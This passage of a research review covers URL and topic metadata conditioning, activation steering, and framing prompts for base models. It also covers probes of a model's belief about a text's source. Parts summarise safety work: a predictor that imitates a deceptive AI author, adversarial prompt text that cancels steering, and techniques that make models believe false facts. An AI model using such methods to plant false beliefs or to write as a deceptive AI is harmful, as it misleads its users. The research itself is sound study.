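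They also tried two real sites, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts and a children's trivia site. They tested only the MeCo model on these, with no worked examples in the prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| URL in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
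| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia site's URL produced a score 7.3 points higher than 4chan's on CommonsenseQA. Compared with using no URL, the trivia site's raised the score by 6.2 points and 4chan's lowered it by 1.1. The paper's introduction attributes a gain of about 6 points on this kind of question to the invented *factquizmaster.com*, but its table reports the gain for *factmonster.com*.

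The URL made more difference here than in prompts with five worked examples, where the average gain was half a point. The mixture formula predicts this. Five quiz questions with answers already indicate that the document is a quiz, so a label adds little. A bare question leaves more doubt about the kind of document.

To measure toxicity, Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, either from an empty prompt or after the URL of English Wikipedia, and scored them with an automatic classifier. The Wikipedia URL lowered average toxicity for both models, and more for MeCo. Because the prompt contained only the URL, the test doesn't show whether the URL would still have an effect in front of text that already reads like an abusive forum thread.

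### URLs against topic and format labels

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label on the same data. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with a label in front of 90% of the documents and an empty label in front of the rest. One kind of label was the full URL, and another was a quality score from 0 to 5. A third, the closest to genre, gave the document's topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". Classifiers assigned each document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats.

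Of the labels tested, only the URL made the training loss fall faster than in ordinary training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the URL model averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 for the ordinary model. The topic-and-format model also scored 46.7, and the quality-score model scored 46.6. The URL model matched the ordinary model's final score after only 60 billion tokens. Without worked examples, the URL model scored almost the same as the ordinary model, 46.9 against 46.7.

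The amount of information in a label may explain part of this. A label that combines topic and format has 576 possible values, so for an ideal predictor it can lower the total loss on a document by at most log₂ 576, or 9.2 bits, on average. On a document of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.01 bits per token. A full URL can contain far more information, including words from the page's title.

This result seems to conflict with the success of the topic phrases in the MeCo experiments, but those phrases were free text and could divide the documents much more finely than 576 categories. Fan and colleagues also suggest that the groups a model infers from URLs may differ from the predefined ones. Adding quality scores to the URLs lowered the average to 46.1, below that of ordinary training.

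They also could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their version scored 46.7 when tested with worked examples, the same as ordinary training. This makes the size of the benefit uncertain, but it doesn't refute the original result, because the data, models and testing software all differed.

Topic and format labels were more useful for steering. Fan and colleagues amplified the effect of a label by combining two predictions, one with the label and one without:

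p(w | x, no label) × [p(w | x, label) / p(w | x, no label)]^γ

The resulting probabilities need rescaling to sum to 1. With γ = 0 the label has no effect, with γ = 1 it has its normal effect, and larger values exaggerate that effect. If a word has a probability of 0.02 without the label and 0.06 with it, then γ = 1.5 gives about 0.10 before rescaling.

The models continued 50 prompts on health and 50 on history, and GPT-4o scored the continuations from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and correctness. The table shows how much the score changed between no label and a label with γ = 1.5.

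| Prompts | Label | Model trained with that label | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| health | URL | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| health | topic and format | +1.06 | −0.09 |
| health | quality score | +0.49 | −0.28 |
| history | URL | +1.03 | +1.57 |
| history | topic and format | +1.80 | +0.85 |
| history | quality score | +1.09 | +1.52 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that training with labels makes a model more steerable. The table clearly supports this only for topic and format. On history, the ordinary model gained more than the labelled one from a URL or a quality score. The scores are also noisy. The ordinary model without a label appears three times for each subject, and its scores range from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history, so differences of half a point mean little.

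The examples show register and topic changing together. The model continued "Paris is known for" with medical discoveries when given the address of a medical news site, with a short numbered list when given that of the *New York Times*, and with a chatty remark about film fans when given Reddit's. The medical version credited the city with discovering insulin and X-rays, neither of which was discovered there. Given a label for a personal blog on fashion, with γ = 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry". A strong label can make a model match the expected kind of document even when that makes the text false.

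### Why labels can weaken inference from short texts

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied how source labels affect a model's own inference about the source. They used artificial text whose true source they knew exactly. Each sequence begins as a single symbol. At each of five levels, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so a finished sequence has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each level has two alternative sets of rules, and a sequence uses one set per level. This gives 2⁵ = 32 grammars, which act as the sources. A full label gives the choice at all five levels, and a partial label gives it for only the first level or the first three.

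One experiment compared 12-layer transformers trained with labels on half of the sequences, and blank placeholders on the other half, with a model trained without labels. All the models were tested without labels. Linear probes were then used to recover the grammar from activations averaged over five neighbouring tokens. On the first five tokens, probes did no better than guessing in the models trained with three or five levels of label, but much better in the model trained without labels. Most of the gap had closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

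They also gave each model the start of a sequence and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically. The table gives the share of correct sequences.

| Levels in the training label | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

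With short prompts, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer prompts, they caught up with the model trained without labels. Those with partial labels did somewhat better than it, but the model with full labels never clearly did.

Higuchi and colleagues base their explanation on the two parts of the mixture formula. Predicting without a label requires both p(w | x, f), how each source continues a text, and p(f | x), how likely each source is given the text so far. An ordinary model is trained on both with every document. A model that receives the label learns the first part more easily, because it doesn't have to infer the source, but it gets less training on the second. When the prompt is long, the source is obvious, so this weakness matters little and the model benefits from knowing each source better. When the prompt is short, the source is uncertain,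 and the model is poor at inferring it.

In the encyclopedia example, a model that has learned both sources perfectly but hasn't learned to update from the preceding text would give the word *approximately* a probability of 0.038 after three sentences, instead of 0.178.

The account fits the finding that URL training helped only when the prompt contained worked examples, but it leaves one result of the grammar experiment puzzling. When tested without labels, all four models had next-token losses within 0.0005 of one another at every position reported. Higuchi and colleagues attribute this to the benefit and the harm cancelling out, but it would be a strange coincidence for them to cancel so precisely at every position. A sequence counts as correct only if it is entirely grammatical, so models may fail the test because of mistakes that hardly affect the average loss. The test also accepts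 sequences that mix rules from different grammars, so a failure isn't necessarily a failure to identify the source.

When the models received labels at test time, their loss was much lower. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a similar effect for web text from different continents. Models given labels for a text's origin in both training and testing had the lowest perplexity on text from their own continent. A single worldwide model with labels also predicted each region's text better than one without labels.

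When the label comes at the end of a document instead of the start, the model has to predict it from the text. *Beyond URLs* (2025), a follow-up from Fan's group, found that this can speed up training when the label is a coarse quality score or fine-grained information about the text's domain, such as its topic. Detailed quality scores worked less well. The model seemed to specialise in judging quality, and it predicted topic less accurately than a model trained with coarse scores. Because the label follows the whole text, this mainly trains the model to make inferences from long passages, and it may do little for short prompts.

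Developers of large models have begun to use labels of this kind. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes training texts that are each preceded by a label giving the content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. At first the loss covered both the label and the text, and later only the text. Because nothing precedes the label, the loss on it can teach the model how common each combination is (the prior p(f)), but not how to infer the source from a passage.

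### Labels in a separate channel

A URL in a prompt is still text, and later text can outweigh it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *Steerable by Design* with a corpus from Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model infers the source from the context, so whoever writes the context can switch it into a "Reddit mode" with a few sentences in the style of Reddit. The team therefore built models that receive labels through a separate input, which the text cannot change.

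Their labels come from a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for the base version of Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model. They removed features that were very rare, very common or hard to interpret, which left 16,261. Then they grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the groups that best covered the training text. For their larger model, this gave 844 units, each with a description in plain English. The median unit has five features. A unit counts as active in a passage if any of its features activates there.

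They cut educational web pages into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and ran each through Gemma separately, so that its label would describe only that segment. The label lists some active units and some inactive ones. Unlike a URL, it can change from one passage of a document to the next. It also describes the text that the model is about to predict, so it contains information that the preceding text lacks. They spliced the training text to make earlier passages less useful for predicting later ones, which made the model rely more on the labels.

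One transformer, the encoder, processes the labels. Another, the decoder, writes the text and can read the encoder's vectors through a connection called cross-attention. No connection runs the other way, so the text cannot alter the encoder's vectors. In ordinary use nobody supplies labels, so the model also learns to predict the active units of the next segment and uses its predictions as the next label. A user steers the model by shifting these labels towards a chosen target.

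The text can still affect the labels indirectly, because the model bases its predictions on what it has read. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this.

They trained two models, with about 3 billion and 412 million parameters, and compared the larger one with three others of similar size. One was Pythia-2.8B, which they had fine-tuned on mostly the same conversations. The others were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, each trained on more than 20 times as many tokens. On these models they tried prompts, vectors added to the activations and separate fine-tuning for each concept. A language model judged how strongly each reply expressed the requested concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction.

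The larger model steered more strongly than any of these methods did on Pythia. Adding a vector to Pythia's activations came close only at strengths that ruined the text. But a version of Pythia fine-tuned further to follow a steering instruction in its prompt steered more strongly than the larger model. The larger model steered as strongly as Qwen and SmolLM3 did with a simple prompt, but its replies were of lower quality. It also scored a little below Pythia on most of the general benchmarks reported, such as 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU. Castillo and colleagues blame this on repeating a small data set almost ten times.

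The smaller model allows a fairer comparison because an ordinary decoder with 399 million parameters was trained on the same data. Steering was far stronger in the model with the separate channel, or far more fluent at the same strength. Both the smaller and larger models with this channel also generally kept more of their steering than the comparison models when an adversary added text to the prompt to cancel it.

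The descriptions of the units were a poor guide to their effects. To steer towards a concept described in one sentence, Castillo and colleagues first picked the units whose descriptions were most similar to it. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with a target calculated from example texts. Training a correction on other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41. A user who wanted formal legal prose therefore could not rely on switching on a unit with that description.

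The steering tests measured whether a concept was present, and a reply can mention a concept without becoming a different kind of document. Nobody has yet tested whether this channel can turn a news report into a letter while keeping its topic fixed. Labels of this kind also take far more computing to produce than website names, which already come with most web text. Labelling enough text to train the larger model without repetition would take about half as much computing as the training itself.

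## Framing a prompt to condition a predictor

Only a model's developer can add source labels to its training data. But someone with a finished base model, which continues text and has had no assistant training, can try to set the source by writing the opening of the document they want. To get a summary of the evidence on a drug, they could type the name of a medical journal, a title, some authors and the first words of an abstract, and let the model write the rest. The frame is the part of a prompt that makes it look like a certain kind of document. Conditioning means choosing a predictor's input so that its likely continuation is the text one wants.

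Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) built a safety proposal on this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argue that training a model to predict is relatively unlikely to give it hidden goals, because prediction is such a simple objective. Users could then get valuable work from the model by having it predict what capable people would write. Their running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

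### What a prompt tells a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts camera footage. The model's "camera" is the whole process of people writing text, posting it online and collecting it for training. A prompt specifies what the camera recorded, which may differ from what happened, and the model has to infer what probably produced the recording. Suppose the prompt is a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might continue as if he had gone home to his family, while one trained on more text about him, including the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, might continue as if there had been an earthquake.

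Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple frame on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. With "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is an alignment research organization), it wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. The frame changed what the text was supposed to be, but they point out that this doesn't show whether the text is the model's best attempt at a solution.

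Under the mixture formula, an ideal predictor draws its continuations from each source in proportion to p(f | x), the probability it assigns to source f given the text x so far. If the intended source has probability 0.9 when the prompt ends, about one continuation in ten comes from some other source. The model's own words then become part of *x*. Averaged over many continuations, the probability stays at 0.9, but within each one it drifts towards 0 or 1 as the text comes to resemble one source more than the rest. The frame therefore has to bring the probability close to 1 before the model starts writing, and any text added after the frame, such as a question or a retrieved document, must not lower it again.

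### Reasons for optimism

A probe needs only about a hundred tokens to tell two novels apart, and a journal's title page is a far stronger clue than a passage of narrative. Models also use some of this information, though the evidence is stronger for code and foreign languages than for genres of English. Framing a prompt can also change the answer, as the URL of the children's trivia site did. But that model was trained with URLs, and most users have to rely on models that were not.

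### An invented journal article

This example and its numbers are invented. A user wants the results of a medical trial that nobody has run yet. The prompt has the title, abstract and section headings of a journal article, and its style is consistent with three sources. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a real article, 0.02 to fiction that imitates an article and 0.08 to machine-written text. The user then adds a publication date decades after the model's training data ends. Real articles almost never have such a date except by mistake, while fiction is often set in the future and machine-written text sometimes gets dates wrong.

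| Source | Belief before the date | Probability of the date | Product | Belief after the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real article | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 5% |
| fiction | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00100 | 53% |
| machine-written text | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00080 | 42% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.00189. One line of text has reduced the probability of a real article from 90% to 5%, though the prompt still has the headings, passive voice and hedging of an academic paper. A reader who checked only the genre would miss this change, because all three sources produce text that looks like a journal article. The sources differ in who produced the text and whether a trial took place, and a genre label indicates neither.

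Adding more academic prose would do little to fix the frame. The odds that the text is a real article are now 1 to 20. Returning to a 90% probability requires odds of 9 to 1, so the added text would have to be 180 times as likely in a real article as in the other sources. A good imitation reads much like a real article, so each added sentence would raise the odds only slightly.

Leaving out the date would keep the model's belief that the article is real at 90%, but the model would then most likely write an article from the present. Hubinger and colleagues discuss two ways to make future dates more credible. One is to train on text in the order it was written, so that the model always predicts text newer than what it has already trained on. The other is to label training documents with reliable dates and URLs. If such training raised the probability that a real article carries the date from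 0.0001 to 0.01, the model's belief that the article is real would be 83%. The model may still allow for mislabelling, because a label is only an observation.

One suggestion for keeping a predictor from mistaking a real article for fiction is to add evidence that a hoax would rarely have. The prompt could include reports of the same article on several different days, technical reviews by independent experts and signed endorsements. Each item helps only if it accompanies real articles much more often than fictional ones, and a novelist can invent a favourable review as easily as an abstract.

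### Signs of the wrong source in GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues found hints of the date problem in text-davinci-002, an earlier GPT-3.5 model. When they asked it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a July-dated report of snow in New York. They take this as only weak evidence that the model treats text from the future as fiction.

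In one example, the same model also drifted towards a machine author. It wrote a short essay under the title "The future of AI" and ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. When the question of authorship came directly after the title, it named "Sophia" instead. The essay may have been evidence of a machine author, or a byline at the end of an article may be more common in machine-written text. The model's tuning as an assistant may also have caused the drift.

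Prompting a predictor for better work can make it more likely to predict text written by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 would have come from a top human player and by 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. A prompt framed as a complete solution to a famous open problem may have the same effect. Their main safety worry is that the most probable author could be a deceptive AI, and that the model would then write what such an AI would write.

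A model can also assign some probability to the text being a prompt, since its training data may contain prompts and their outputs. If the text is a prompt, the likely continuation is more of that prompt. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a lesser problem, because a model that only extends prompts is useless and developers will have to fix it anyway.

### Prompts that name a source

Some frames only name the source. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) tests whether phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" make models quote more from their training data. It measures quoting with the QUIP-Score, the share of an answer's 25-character strings that appear word for word in Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles scored 99.9% and random documents from the Pile 17.0%. Weller and colleagues also checked 50 answers by hand in each score band and found false claims in 20% of those scoring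 below 25% and 6% of those scoring above 75%.

The table gives ChatGPT's results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The phrases come after the question, and both scores are percentages.

| Added words | QUIP-Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 33.0 | 30.2 |
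| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 |

The plain instruction raised both scores by one or two points. The last phrase is closest to a frame in Hubinger's sense, because it sets up a document in which a quotation comes next. With that phrase, the model quoted slightly more but gave fewer correct answers. Perhaps it produced text that sounded like a quotation whether or not it contained the answer.

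Across other models, the best instruction improved quoting and accuracy by 5% to 105% relative to no instruction. Phrases that told a model to avoid Wikipedia left quoting unchanged or reduced it, so the meaning of the added words matters. Nearly all the models had been trained to follow instructions, so these gains may come from following a request rather than from a shift in the probabilities the models assign to sources. A follow-up, *Verifiable by Design* (2024), fine-tuned a model to prefer whichever of its answers had the higher QUIP-Score.

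*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that language models consistently prefer some named sources to others, and that the strength of these preferences depends on the model's size and the kind of source. Naming a journal in a prompt may therefore bring out the model's bias for or against that journal as well as the journal's style.

### Prompting as evidence, steering as a change of prior

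A frame changes the belief over sources through text. Steering might change the same belief directly, in the activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the text of a prompt as evidence for a concept and steering as a change in the concept's prior probability. Their formula for the log-odds of the concept is

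log o = b + a m + γ N^(1−α)

Here *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, *m* is the steering strength, *b* is the starting log-odds, and *a*, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The exponent makes each additional example have less effect than the one before.

As a made-up example, suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero at 36 examples, since √36 = 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this crossover point to 16 examples, and subtracting 2 raises it to 64.

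The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that regards life as meaningless. Each prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that fit the persona, followed by a new question. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula on some steering strengths and tested it on others. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and its predicted crossover points at 0.97 with the real ones. High correlations are fairly easy to get when all the curves rise in an S shape, so the crossover points are better evidence that the two effects add together.

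If frames work this way, a small change in wording could make a large difference near the crossover and almost none far from it. Adding 2 to log-odds of −1 raises a belief from 0.27 to 0.73, but adding 2 to log-odds of 4 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998. A writer who tests a frame with a few samples could easily miss how close it is to the crossover. Later text that lowers the log-odds by 4 would bring a belief of 0.982 back down to one half.

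The study tests only a persona and its opposite, using uniform examples, whereas a frame has many possible sources and mixes titles, names, dates and prose. Steering had no clear effect in one model, Phi-4-mini. The formula can't distinguish a change of prior from a fixed piece of extra evidence, because both add a constant to the log-odds. Calling steering a change of prior is therefore an interpretation, which assumes that the effect of steering doesn't depend on the input.

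### Fictional and factual frames in activations

Other experiments measured how a frame affects a model's internal representation of facts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to distinguish factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. The training data included prompts stating that today is "opposite day", so that the probes couldn't rely on the answer the model was about to give.

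They then replayed conversations in which the assistant takes on a role. In one, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After this conversation, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. Accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Fiction had much less effect. The probe's readings barely changed after the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one under test.

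A model's factual answers may stay almost intact when everyone in the conversation treats a story as fiction, but they can reverse when the model seems to have adopted a role. The comparison covers only a few conversations and two stories, all in chat format. A base model continuing a fictional journal article has no user who asked for fiction, so it might behave more like the role-playing assistant.

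Simply stating something in a prompt seems to be a weak way to change what a model treats as fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a special tag in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open chat model. They read its activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes more likely in the output. Words such as *false* and *wrong* were much more prominent than when the prompt contained no fact. The original model seldom wrote answers that accepted the false fact, so for this measurement Sutradhar and Roger fed it text written by another version of the model. Reading the activations on the prompt alone gave similar results.

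The original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in only 9% of answers to simple questions. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned it on synthetic documents, each preceded by a tagged fact that the document assumes to be true. As in MeCo, they computed the loss only on the document. The rate on new facts rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The words *false* and *wrong* also became rare in the activations. Under repeated challenges from the user, the tagged facts held up less well than facts trained directly into a model.

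These experiments suggest that a frame like "this article is from 2050" can fail in two ways. The model may infer that the text comes from a fictional source, or it may treat the date as a claim in the prompt and continue the text without relying on it.

### Checking a frame with a probe

A user could run a probe on the prompt to detect a failing frame before the model writes anything. In the invented example, the probe would need to be trained to distinguish real, fictional and machine-written journal articles, all matched in topic and layout. If it is run at every token of the prompt, the probability it assigns to a real article should fall at the date. During generation, the user could discard any sample in which that probability drops below a chosen threshold.

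Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) came close to such a check in *Stories in Space*, though with themes of short stories instead of kinds of document. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct synthetic stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how well a genre, such as adventure, fitted the story so far. Separately, they ran the story without any question and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the last token's activation. The typical error was about 0.9 points on the 0 to 10 scale.

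Their use of the model's own ratings as the target suits frames better than true labels would, because a frame works if the model believes the text comes from the intended source, whatever its true source. A probe trained on true labels learns whatever separates real articles from imitations, so it might classify a prompt as an imitation even when the model continues it as a real article. The ratings are still answers to a question, though, and a model may rate a text as fiction without continuing it as fiction.

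A probe for frames could mislead its user in several other ways:

- **Classes that are too broad.** A probe for academic prose would report no change when the date appears. One trained without matched layouts might only detect headings.
- **The wrong token.** Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied sentences such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The activations that store "blue" carry no mark of whether it is a belief or a fact. A separate mechanism, at the position of the question, selects which one to use. Steele (2026) extended the result in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, where a set of directions trained to control one kind of context, such as belief, also controlled fictional, counterfactual and past or future ones. A probe on the tokens of a reported trial result might therefore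 miss that the trial is fictional.
- **A change of meaning.** Lampinen and colleagues found that the same factuality probe can give reversed readings later in a conversation, and that steering can also have opposite effects at different points. A genre probe trained on short passages may not work the same way after a long frame.
- **Selection.** A user who tries hundreds of frames and keeps the one with the best probe score will tend to find frames that exploit the probe's errors. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge a similar problem in their own work, since they used reinforcement learning to reduce how often the model cited the prompt, which made their main measure harder to trust.

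Comparing the same sentence in different roles would address part of the first problem. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) presented a sentence as an instruction, as evidence or as a distraction, and trained a linear readout to distinguish the three roles. A frame probe could likewise be trained on one results paragraph placed in a real article, a novel and a chatbot's reply.

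### Linking genre activations to answers

Even a reliable probe would only show that a frame had changed the activations, not that this change altered the answers. None of these experiments measured both activations and answers for different kinds of document. *Stories in Space* found that steering the model along its genre directions changed its genre ratings, but it didn't test answers to factual questions.

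An experiment on a base model could use medical questions that journals and forums tend to answer differently. Each question would appear in a journal frame and a forum frame that have the same layout and length and don't contain the answer. Researchers would record the probability that the probe gives to a journal source at the end of the frame, and then the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

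The mixture formula predicts how the probability of a correct answer should change with the model's belief about the source. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 when it is certain that the text is a journal article and 0.5 when it is certain that it is a forum post. Raising its belief in the journal from 0.2 to 0.9 should then raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.56 to 0.77. Using several versions of each frame that differ in how convincing they are would provide intermediate points.

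This correlation could come from something else in the frame, such as vocabulary that hints at the answer. To test this, researchers would keep the forum frame and steer the activations towards the journal direction until the probe reads 0.9. If the belief causes the change, the answers should improve about as much as they do with the journal frame, and steering the other way in the journal frame should undo the gain. A random vector of the same length and a direction for layout would be controls. The steering might need to cover several layers. In *Stories in Space*, later layers cancelled the effect of probe directions added at a single layer, but steering across seven layers worked.

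Steering one genre in that study also changed the ratings of related genres, so the researchers would need to check the belief in every source, not only in journals. Under the formula, changing the belief over sources can raise the probability of the correct answer to about 0.8 at most. If steering raised it well above that, the direction would have to be changing something else too, perhaps by making the model more careful in general. If the probe's reading rose and the answers stayed the same, the frame would be changing only the style of the text.
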